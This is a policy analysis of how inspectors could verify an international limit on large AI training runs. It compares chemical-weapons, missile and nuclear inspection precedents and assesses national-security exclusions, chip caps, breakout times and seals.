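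Limits on the analysis of chemical samples can hide more than they need to. The inspected state may restrict the analysis to whether a sample contains chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. To enforce this, the OPCW used software that could hide results at five levels. At the strictest level, the chemist saw only a yes or a no for the most dangerous listed chemicals, and could not tell how good the match was or whether the machine was working. The software would also miss a new agent not on the lists. Tucker records a simpler proposal, in which the team would run its analyses while the inspected state's officials watched.

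The team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning. The state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the OPCW not to circulate unrelated confidential information. The report must also assess how much access the state gave and whether this was enough for the team to do its job, so restrictions such as covering a room go on record.

### Many trials, but no challenge

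No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No member had requested the convention's formal investigation of alleged use either. Governments had asked for ad hoc missions instead, including in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Britain. At the end of May 2025, 51 member states had still not named the point of entry that an inspection team would use.

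Tucker suggests that this reluctance arises partly because a request may expose intelligence sources and the accused state may respond with a challenge of its own. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states tend not to use such powers against a violator backed by a great power. They propose that unusual patterns of computing should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would help with smaller states, but the United States and China would still have to let inspectors in.

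Members can also question another state through the convention's clarification procedure, which gives that state ten days to reply and does not involve an inspection. Britain and four other European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned in prison with the toxin epibatidine. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called on Russia to answer questions put to it under this procedure.

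DESNZ's *OPCW inspection guidance 2016*, from Britain's energy department, also describes routine inspections, in which inspectors visit declared industrial plants each year to compare them with what states have reported. If a plant has a standing agreement with the OPCW, inspectors have unimpeded access within the boundaries it sets. Data centres could have similar agreements, so that inspectors and operators would not have to argue during a visit over each item to be covered. However, visiting a plant that the state chose to declare is a much easier test of managed access than searching a suspected weapons site.

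Trial inspections come closer to that test. By 2002, Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held them. John Walker, a British Foreign Office specialist, concluded from trials at British government sites that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided." He added that the access should have limits and that the site must prepare carefully.

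The trials also showed how easily the two sides can lose trust in each other. Inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt the host was leading them. In one British exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer had secret instructions to gather intelligence, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. Briefings at American military sites were among the worst in the exercises because the hosts tended to reveal as little as possible.

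These exercises are good evidence that a military site can admit inspectors without revealing its main secrets. They are much weaker evidence that inspectors can catch cheating, because the hosts had agreed to take part and had no real violation to conceal. The teams were also small, around ten people, while a large site might need 30 or more.

### How missile inspectors worked with limited views

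American and Soviet inspectors inspected each other's most sensitive sites. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how the Americans watched every truck leaving Votkinsk to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Their post was at the gate, so they could check what came out without following production inside. The sensor described earlier further limited what they could see.

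The 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons let inspectors count the warheads on a missile. The inspected side could cover the warheads first, as long as the covers did not prevent the count. Inspectors learned how many warheads the missile carried but could not study their design. Under the treaty, the two sides also exchanged telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, which gave each side some technical information without a visit.

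Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, writes that these on-site inspections "mostly involved simple measurement". He found no known major failure of verification under the 1987 treaty, START or its successor, New START, though only a few known attempts at serious cheating have tested the strongest nuclear verification systems. He is fairly hopeful about AI if researchers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data and software on them.

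Missile inspectors can check a treaty's limit on the number of warheads by counting them through a cover. AI inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but counting would not be enough because the reference agreement limits what chips do. A chip used in a forbidden training run looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

### A data centre with three halls

Suppose inspectors ask whether a data centre has carried out an undeclared training run above 10^25 FLOP in the past 90 days. Halls A and B each hold 10,000 chips, and hall C, which is classified, holds 5,000. As in the earlier example, each chip can sustain 400 trillion operations a second. The operator says hall A serves customers, hall B completed a declared run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and hall C does defence work. The state and the inspectors have agreed on the access described below.

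| Hall | What inspectors count, photograph or measure | What the operator covers | Substitute evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: customer services | Count all racks; open 50 of their choice to count and photograph chips; trace network cables | Screens, customer names, customers' data | Summary job records; measured capacity of the links between groups of chips |
| B: declared training run | Count all racks; open 50 of their choice; photograph chips and serial numbers; read the power meter | Program code, training data, model weights | Start and stop times; records of chip use; a repeat of selected parts of the run |
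| C: classified work | Count racks under covers; measure incoming power and outside network links; take no photographs | Screens, labels, cables inside the hall, equipment other than AI chips | A partial view of ten racks that the inspectors choose; power and cooling records for the 90 days |

Proposals for AI inspections contain most of these elements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting visits to randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest clusters, where inspectors would look for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, would allow less physical access to sensitive facilities in return for more technical checks. Power use, heat and network capacity could provide clues from outside a closed hall.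 In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, inspectors would check the wiring and installation of monitoring devices, and only information agreed in advance would leave the site.

**Hall A.** In 90 days, these chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for three training runs at the threshold. The best evidence that they did not do so is the cabling. Chips must constantly exchange large updates during training, whereas a small group can answer customers' questions with little contact with the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but only slow links to the outside. Inspectors could confirm such a layout without reading any code.

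But inspectors would see only how the cables ran on the day of the visit. The operator might have rewired the hall the week before. Seals or cameras from an earlier visit would help rule that out, but a first inspection would have neither. Inspectors also could not rule out a new training method that works over slow links. Scher and Thiergart count advances in such methods among the main difficulties for verification.

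**Hall B.** The declared run would have kept all 10,000 chips busy for about 87 of the 90 days. The remaining time allows only about 0.1 × 10^25 FLOP of other work, well below the threshold. To hide a forbidden run, the operator would have to exaggerate the declared one. A real run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP plus a secret run of 10^25 would use the same chips for the same time, and the power meter could show nearly the same total.

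The records of chip use might expose the deception, but the operator produced them. A stronger check would be to repeat parts of the declared run, chosen by the inspectors, and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak code or data, but they call such a facility "a tall order". Until one exists, inspectors can confirm that hall B had the capacity for the declared run, but not that the hall spent all 87 days on it.

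**Hall C.** At full use for 90 days, this hall could have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for one forbidden run. If the meter shows that the chips were nearly idle for half the period, the hall could have performed at most 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the remaining time. That is too little to complete a forbidden run alone, although the hall could have contributed to one spread over several sites. If the meter shows heavy use throughout, the inspectors can't tell whether the chips were training a model or analysing satellite pictures.

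Seeing ten racks matters because this calculation depends on the type of chip. Suppose hall C has 80 racks and the operator has put faster, undeclared chips in eight of them. Ten racks chosen at random would have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one of the eight. Inspectors need to see the chips for this check, but not what is running on them.

The visit would therefore give a good count of the chips, reasonable evidence about hall B and weaker evidence about hall A. It might establish only a maximum for hall C. Inspectors could one day learn more about the work itself from cryptographic and hardware checks, but most of the methods Scher and Thiergart surveyed still need years of development.

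### When managed access becomes refusal

A restriction can be judged by whether the inspectors' report would be different if the state had cheated. If the report would be the same either way, the state has effectively refused the inspection, even if it let the team spend three days on the site. In hall C, access to ten racks of the inspectors' choice and an independent power meter passes this test, at least for a large violation. If the state chooses the racks and provides its own meter readings, the evidence is much weaker. If it offers only a letter stating that the hall is used for defence work, the inspectors learn nothing about whether it cheated, because a violator would send the same letter.

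Delay can have the same effect. Tucker reports that inspectors must collect chemical samples about 48 hours before leaving to get the results in time. In an 84-hour inspection, a state can use up the period for sampling a building by arguing over it for 36 hours, without ever refusing access. The team could then sample there only if the state agreed to an extension or the samples went to an outside laboratory.

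Inspectors have little power to prevent this. The experts at Tucker's workshop held that a state can use a managed-access technique only if the team agrees. But the convention gives the state a right to protect sensitive installations and lets it decide whether to partly remove a cover. If the team and the state can't agree, the cover stays on. The team can record this in its report, and the Executive Council then has to decide what to do.

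Tucker's experts thought a violator would almost certainly refuse to let inspectors into a building containing filled chemical weapons, because refusal would do it less political damage than discovery. But a state with no weapons to hide may also refuse, as Iraq did, so refusal is only weak evidence of guilt, though it isn't evidence of compliance either.

An AI agreement could reduce the ambiguity by requiring inspectors to report how much computing they could not account for. If the state closed hall C completely and offered no substitute evidence, inspectors could not verify its claim that the hall held 5,000 chips. Even if they accepted that number, they would have to record the hall's full 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP as unexplained.

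## Deciding which computing counts as military or intelligence use

In the three-hall example, inspectors could not look closely at hall C because its operator said it did defence work. An agreement with a national-security exclusion has to specify when a hall qualifies for it. Suppose a company runs a data centre with 10,000 chips, and a defence ministry rents 1,000 of them to study satellite pictures with an adapted version of the company's own model. At 400 trillion operations a second each, the 10,000 chips could perform about 12.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and the rented ones about 1.3 × 10^25. Excluding the whole building because the ministry uses part of it would hide enough computing for twelve training runs a year at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while excluding only the rented chips would hide enough for one.

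### Why missile silos are easier to classify

The reference agreement covers every run above a compute threshold, whoever ordered it, so inspectors do not have to distinguish military runs from civilian ones. If states add a national-security exclusion, someone has to decide which runs it covers.

Daley applies two tests devised by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on physical differences, how developers make each version, where armed forces deploy theirs, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how many different uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need a closer look at a technology with low distinguishability, and that look is more dangerous to the inspected state if the technology is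 also highly integrated.

Long-range missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites surrounded by a lot of equipment. American intelligence could now tell the two apart from a distance, and negotiators stopped asking for inspections in the talks on limiting these missiles. Missiles also had few uses, so watching them revealed little about the rest of the Soviet armed forces.

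In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union held talks on banning anti-satellite weapons but never agreed on a ban. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but could not find a way for the Soviets to check that the shuttle was harmless. Satellites by then served navigation, targeting, shipping and much else, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might disclose too much.

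Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. Of the 24 weapons technologies they examined, five fell into it at some point. Of those five, only biotechnology was covered by a treaty, and that treaty had serious verification problems.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and a shared cluster fits their description, since an operator can switch it from commercial to military work by loading different software. But their forecast is about limits on military AI systems, where inspectors might have to read the code to learn what a system is for. A threshold that applies to every large run avoids much of that difficulty, but a broad national-security exclusion brings it back.

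States could leave AI in weapons and other mobile devices out of an agreement on large training runs and lose almost nothing. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on such AI to face severe political obstacles. A drone whose chip performed 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The agreement can therefore exclude the drone and focus on the data centre that trained its software.

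### Civilian companies with military customers

American defence agencies already depend on the companies that train the largest commercial models. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a department-wide generative AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).

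On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use commercial AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia, Oracle and the start-up Reflection (Breaking Defense, 2026). It left out Anthropic after a dispute over the company's restrictions on military use (Martin, 2026). Until that dispute, Anthropic's Claude had been one of very few large language models approved for those networks. It was approved through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software platforms and cloud services that hosted it (Fortune, 2026).

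Operators keep classified networks apart from the public internet, usually on separate machines, so these agreements do not prove that classified and commercial jobs share chips. Classified and commercial work overlap in the companies and models they use. A company can train a model once on its commercial cluster, sell it to the public, and install a copy on a classified network. Inspectors would most want to see that training run, which serves both kinds of customer.

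Since the mid-2010s, China has promoted a similar overlap through a national policy it calls military-civil fusion. Civilian industry and the armed forces are supposed to share technology and facilities, and the People's Liberation Army buys from civilian firms as well as state arms manufacturers. Outsiders can learn from such a purchase who the supplier is, but not which data centre does the work. The link between the two sectors is therefore easier to establish than the amount of Chinese military computing done on commercial clusters.

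### Four ways to draw the line

An agreement could define excluded computing by where it takes place, who owns or operates the chips, what job the chips are doing, or which model they are training or running.

| Exclusion by | What the state declares | Who classifies it | How commercial work could move under it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | The boundary of each excluded site, or only a list of the sites open to inspection | The defence or intelligence ministry, before inspectors arrive | A company builds its next cluster inside a military base |
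| Owner or operator | The agencies and contractors whose chips are excluded | The government, using ownership records and contracts | A ministry buys a cluster and lets the company go on using it |
| Workload | The chips each excluded job uses, and when it starts and stops | The agency that orders the job | The agency labels a commercial training run as defence work |
| Model | A name or digital fingerprint for each excluded model | The agency, with the developer | The developer calls a model military during training and sells it later |

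A boundary around a site is the easiest of these to check. Inspectors know which buildings they may not enter, and satellites can show whether those buildings are growing. The main danger is that the state draws the boundary too widely. India's nuclear programme is a useful precedent. India has nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2005 it agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA, in return for civilian nuclear trade with the United States.

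India's Ministry of External Affairs published the country's plan the next year in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). The plan offered for inspection 14 of the 22 ordinary power reactors that were running or under construction, which would raise the inspected share of their capacity from 19% to 65% by 2014. The choice was "solely an Indian determination". A facility would stay off the civilian list if it stood in a "larger hub of strategic significance", even if it did no strategic work in normal times. A comparable rule for AI would let a state exclude a commercial data centre from inspection because it stood near military or intelligence facilities.

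India also kept two fast breeder reactors at Kalpakkam off the list. Such reactors are well suited to making plutonium. The Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* notes that India alone would decide whether future ones counted as civilian. At the Tarapur reprocessing plant, India accepted inspections only during "campaigns", the periods when the plant handles safeguarded material.

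Belfer Center's *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* describes three groups of facilities rather than two: military, inspected civilian, and uninspected civilian. It adds that some civilian plants may contribute to India's stock of uninspected weapons-usable material. Carlson (2018), in *India's Nuclear Safeguards*, calls the area between military and civilian material an unverified grey zone. A data centre that admitted inspectors only while it ran declared commercial jobs would create a similar zone, because inspectors would not know what the same chips did at other times.

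Ownership would be hard to use as a test, though it may seem simpler because governments already keep records of it. Several companies may take part in one job, as Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon did when Claude ran on classified networks. If any defence contractor could claim the exclusion, most of the largest American AI developers would qualify. The list of qualifying companies would also be unstable, since Anthropic went from favoured supplier to being left out within a year.

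A test based on state ownership would affect the two countries very differently. China's large telecommunications companies are state-owned and run commercial data centres, whereas private companies own most comparable American data centres. The narrowest exclusion would cover only chips that a defence or intelligence agency owns and operates itself. It would cover nothing in the opening example, because the ministry rents its chips.

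A workload exclusion would cover only those 1,000 rented chips, and only while they worked for the ministry. It hides the least if states apply it honestly, but inspectors would struggle to check whether a workload was the ministry's. Scher and Thiergart think it is already difficult to classify a chip's activity from outside measurements such as power use when a state is trying to deceive inspectors, though temporary access to the code might help. Even a good classifier of this kind would distinguish only training from inference, not a defence ministry's training run from a bank's. Evidence such as the data and the customer's instructions could distinguish the two runs, but the ministry wants to protect that evidence.

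Model-based exclusions suit rules about how states use finished models better than rules about training. Developers can identify a finished model by a short code calculated from its weights, but the weights keep changing until training ends, so an agency would have to classify a model that does not yet exist. Afterwards, a small amount of further training changes both the weights and the code. If the agreement treated all versions of a model as one, the ministry's adapted version in the example could bring the company's commercial model under the exclusion. Declaring the model also creates a security risk. Cheverton (2025) warns in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* that a public or leaked register of commercial models could help an enemy if defence tools are built on those models.

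The most workable choice is probably to exclude a short list of sites that government agencies own and operate, and to open everything else to inspection, whoever the customer is. A ministry that rented commercial chips would then have to accept that inspectors could learn how many it used and for how long. If it objected, it could move the work to one of its own sites, where the exclusion would at least be visible.

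### How European AI law words its exclusions

Two European texts contain exclusions for military and security AI. Neither provides for inspections between rival states, but anyone drafting an agreement would probably start from their wording.

The EU AI Act regulates AI products sold or used in the European Union. The European Union's *Article 2 Scope* excludes systems from the act in so far as they are supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 but kept this wording.

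This is a test of purpose, close to a workload exclusion, and it depends mostly on the word "exclusively". *Recital 24*, in the preamble to the European Union's act, explains how the test applies to mixed uses. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the system must comply with the act, although an army's own use of it remains excluded. If the police later adopt a system built for the army, the act applies from then on. If an army adopts a civilian product, the act does not cover the army's use of it.

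A strict reading of "exclusively" would exclude very little training. If a company sells a model to the public and also supplies it to the Pentagon, the model has a mixed purpose, so the company would have to declare the run that produced it. A regulator can examine a military product when it reaches the civilian market, but that is too late to inspect a training run. If a state labels a run as purely military and releases the model commercially a year later, inspectors would discover the false label long after the run has ended.

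The Council of Europe's (2024) convention on AI and human rights has a broader exclusion. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that these activities will respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. "Related to" covers far more than "exclusively for" and resembles "associated" in the American nuclear exclusion. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely, which the European Commission (2025) attributes to the Council of Europe's founding statute.

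Both texts also exclude much of AI research and development before release. The AI Act leaves out research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The convention leaves out work on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exclusions are reasonable in laws about the effects of AI on people, but the reference agreement is about training, and every training run takes place before release. Copying the scope of either text could therefore exclude the agreement's whole subject, even without mentioning national security.

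### Leaks in both directions

Critics expect these exclusions to end up covering ordinary work. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption" because it applies to private companies as well as the state. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* reports that Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and others complained that almost anything can pass for national security.

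*The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, describes a 2020 ruling by the EU's court on the national-security exception to EU law. The court held that states can invoke the exception only for activities the government carries out itself. When a government obliges private companies to take part, EU law applies. The AI Act rejected that distinction, and Vogiatzoglou thinks this arguably conflicts with the court's case law. Under the court's approach, a commercial cloud would stay open to inspection even if its customer were an intelligence agency.

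Vogiatzoglou also reports fears that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover border control. The court separates serious, present or foreseeable threats to national security from general and permanent risks to public security, but a developer can't know in advance which kind its system will deal with. Even so, she doubts that companies will build systems purely for security agencies in order to escape the act. They might have to maintain two versions of a product to avoid rules that are fairly basic. Her argument is much less reassuring for an inspection agreement, because a state could gain far more by falsely labeling its computing as military or intelligence use.

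Cheverton has the opposite worry, that civil rules affect military and intelligence work despite such exclusions. She calls the boundaries of the exclusions "porous" at best, because civil rules change the products that armed forces buy, add to their cost, and give judges a say in how agencies may operate. Primer AI, which sells software to defence and intelligence agencies, sponsored her paper, but the Pentagon's agreements support her basic point. If inspectors examine the training of a commercial model that the Pentagon later adopts, they learn something about a military tool, even though the inspection agreement excludes its military use.

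Supporters of exclusions argue that security agencies need separate oversight by supervisors with security clearances, who can examine targeting systems or surveillance methods that no foreign inspector should see. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act states that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. It also states that national security has its own operational needs and rules and is the sole responsibility of each member state. Cheverton notes that the United States also has separate rules for AI in defence and intelligence.

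Domestic oversight is a good argument for keeping inspectors away from how agencies use AI, but a poor one for hiding the size of their training runs. Domestic supervisors report to their own government, so neither an American inspector general nor a Chinese military commission could reassure the other government that no forbidden run had taken place.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a proposal to do the reverse and monitor only the computing used to develop military AI. Classification would still be a problem, because states would then have a reason to call military work civilian.

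### Keeping AI data centres away from military sites

States could make AI chips easier to identify by housing them separately, much as armed forces made missiles easier to identify by moving them into silos. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centres off sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can visit without seeing unrelated secrets. They also suggest keeping other kinds of computing out of AI data centres, because other machines that use a lot of power would make the building's power readings hard to interpret. They rate both measures as highly feasible within one or two years.

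Separating military from civilian computing would also remove an excuse for keeping civilian facilities out of inspections, since India's rule about strategic hubs applies only to civilian facilities inside them. India offered to move the fuel core of one research reactor, Apsara, out of the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre so that the IAEA could safeguard it. Separation would make companies and their customers safer in wartime too, because a civilian building that contributes to military action can become a lawful target.

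The biggest drawback of separate military sites is probably the spare capacity they need. Suppose a defence ministry needs 2,000 chips on average but 10,000 in a crisis. On a commercial cloud, it can rent the extra 8,000 when it needs them, and other customers can use them the rest of the time. On a separate site, it has to own all 10,000. The 8,000 that stand idle on average could perform about 10 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, enough for ten forbidden training runs. Unless the agreement also limits what excluded sites can do, a measure meant to help inspectors would create a large reserve of computing that they can't see.

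A separate military cluster is also easier for an enemy to find and attack, so armed forces may prefer to spread their work among commercial buildings. If training over slow links improves, an excluded cluster could contribute to a commercial training run even from hundreds of kilometres away. Inspectors would therefore need to measure the network links between military and commercial sites.

Data centres abroad complicate this because the host country would be the inspected state. If an American company ran Pentagon work in a foreign data centre, the US government would need the host's help to keep inspectors out. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments should work out which workloads belong in which countries before current investments become too costly to reverse. Early planning also matters for separating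 military from civilian computing at home, because choosing a separate site before construction is much cheaper than moving a classified cluster afterwards.

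## Limiting what excluded computing could be used to hide

If an agreement lets each state exclude a short list of sites that its own agencies run, inspectors will not see what the chips there are doing. But inspectors can still work out the most those chips could do, and negotiators can set limits that keep this maximum low.

### How quickly excluded chips could finish a run

The time that a training run takes follows from a simple formula:

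days = FLOP ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a run achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40% sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the rate used in the earlier examples.

| Excluded chips | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
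|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 5.8 days |

Arms-control specialists call this kind of figure a breakout time, the time a state needs to reach the forbidden result after deciding to cheat. It is also the longest warning the other side can get. With 100,000 excluded chips, a state could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, probably before officials in a rival state had agreed on what their first suspicions meant.

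The results depend heavily on the assumptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, assumes 50% utilisation and a less precise number format in which the same chip works about twice as fast. On those figures, 10,000 chips would complete 10^26 FLOP in 117 days instead of 289. A cheating state would use the faster format too, so negotiators should probably plan for the shorter time. Developers also need computing for experiments before a large run, but a state could do many of these experiments at open sites, in runs below the threshold.

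### Percentage caps and common caps

Suppose one state has 10 million AI chips and another has 2 million, and the agreement lets each exclude 5% of them. The first state could then hide 500,000 chips and the second 100,000. If the threshold for a forbidden run is 10^26 FLOP, the first state could finish one in about six days and the second in 29. Over a year, the first could complete 63 such runs and the second 12.

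A common cap of 10,000 chips would give both states the same breakout time of 289 days. For an agreement about training runs, this is a better rule than a percentage cap, because a secret model trained with 10^26 FLOP is equally surprising from either state. A percentage cap also grows with the civilian economy, so a state that doubled its commercial data centres could hide twice as many military chips even if its armed forces had not changed.

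The larger state might well object. Ten thousand chips are only 0.1% of its stock, compared with 0.5% of the smaller state's, and its intelligence agencies may already use far more. If so, it would have to open some of their sites to inspection or stay out of the agreement.

Even the common cap allows one run of 10^26 FLOP a year. Preventing that would require a cap of about 7,900 chips, and preventing a run of 10^25 FLOP would require a cap of about 790. A state could let a run last more than a year, but the model would probably be out of date by the time it was finished.

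The cap also needs a common unit of computing power. If it only counted chips, a state could replace its excluded chips with faster ones and stay within the limit. MIRI's draft uses "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and a chip three times as fast would count as three.

### Declaring totals but not uses

A state could declare the number and type of chips at each excluded site while keeping secret what the chips are used for. If inspectors can't enter to count the chips, they have to infer the number by subtraction. For example, if production and import records show 2,000,000 chips in a country and inspectors count 1,990,000 at open sites, the excluded sites hold at most 10,000.

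This works only if the records are very accurate. An error of 1% in the total is 20,000 chips, twice the cap. MIRI's researchers thought in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Inspectors could count any of these chips they found in open data centres, but the wide range shows how little outsiders know about the total.

Several rules in the draft would make the subtraction more reliable. Chip makers and server companies would hand over several years of sales records, which international inspectors could check by sampling. Even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through companies that kept such records. States would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, so that inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Without that rule, a state could write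 off 10,000 chips as faulty and install them in an excluded hall.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would probably not be enough to stop covert development. It is written for more detailed rules than the reference agreement's, including lists of approved models and forbidden uses. For a simple compute threshold, a small enough total of excluded chips would show that they could not be used to cross it. A state with 500 excluded chips could not complete 10^25 FLOP on them in a year, whatever they were running, but a declared total of 50,000 would prove almost nothing.

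### Time limits

An agreement could also limit how long a hall stays closed to inspectors. The limit should be set in chip-days, the number of chips multiplied by the number of days. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 289,000 chip-days, for example 10,000 chips for 29 days or 1,000 chips for 289 days. If a state could close a hall of 10,000 chips for no more than four weeks at a time, the hall could not quite finish such a run during one closure.

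But developers routinely save a half-trained model and continue later. The state could save its model at the end of the four weeks, copy it to another closed hall and continue training there. The limit would therefore have to cover all excluded sites together over a whole year. An allowance of 289,000 chip-days a year averages about 790 chips, the same as the cap for that threshold. The advantage of a yearly allowance is that a ministry could use very few chips in quiet months and several thousand in a crisis.

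### Slow links and seals

Because training depends on fast links between chips, MIRI's draft would let its technical body limit the speed of those links, as well as the chips' speed and the number formats they use. An intelligence agency that only wanted to run models could accept slow links in an excluded hall. Inspectors would check the cabling and seal the network cabinets before the hall closed to them.

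A seal shows whether anyone has opened something since inspectors last visited. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Seals could also solve part of the problem of spare military capacity. In the earlier example, a defence ministry's separate site had 10,000 chips, of which 8,000 were idle most of the time. Inspectors could seal those 8,000 with the power disconnected. The ministry could break the seals whenever it needed the chips, but not secretly. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 29 days on all 10,000 chips, so a check every two weeks would find the broken seals before the run ended.

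Seals have two weaknesses. A state would have most reason to break them in a crisis, when its rival would be least willing to believe that the chips were for intelligence work. A capable state may also learn to open a seal without leaving a trace. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats seals as one layer of defence and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will also watch the equipment. Chips without power are the easiest to monitor, because inspectors can also check the electricity supply.

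### Submarine fuel and paragraph 14

The IAEA's standard agreement with non-nuclear-weapon states already contains an exclusion with limits on time and a duty to declare totals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid these states to use nuclear material for military purposes other than weapons, such as powering a submarine. Inspectors cannot visit a submarine on patrol, and navies keep their reactor designs secret. Paragraph 14 of the standard agreement therefore lets a state take material out of ordinary inspection for such a use, on these conditions:

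- The state tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons, and that the use does not break any promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes.
- The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which inspections stop.
- Inspections stop only while the material is in the military activity, and they start again when it returns to peaceful use.
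- The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection.

In return, the IAEA may not ask for classified knowledge of the military activity, and its agreement to the arrangement is not approval of that activity. This arrangement is much tighter than the American exclusion in Article 1.b, which the United States can use without reaching any agreement with the IAEA or giving a total.

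Australia may be the first state to complete such an arrangement. Under the AUKUS partnership with Britain and the United States, it plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones that carry conventional weapons. In June 2026 the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, reported in *Agenda item 11* that Australia was still discussing with the IAEA how to account for the nuclear material and inspect the new sites. Inspectors had already used complementary access and taken environmental samples at places connected with the programme.

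The arrangement was still not ready in September, when Britain, on behalf of the three AUKUS partners, answered objections from China. In the UK Foreign Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the British representative told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the finished arrangement would come to the Board "for appropriate action", and denied that anyone meant to bypass it. The phrase leaves open whether the Board would have to approve the text or could just take note of it. Opponents of AUKUS have wanted more control than that, and their main request, according to Noah Mayhew, writing for the European Leadership Network, was for a special committee of the Board to negotiate a model arrangement. A state that wants other governments to examine Australia's exclusion would find it awkward to insist on being the only judge of its own exclusions in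 an AI agreement.

Brazil's case comes under a different agreement, which it shares with Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency. A Brazilian working paper published by the United Nations explains that, under Article 13, "special procedures" for safeguards apply while the material powers a submarine or a prototype. This suggests modified checks more than a complete stop.

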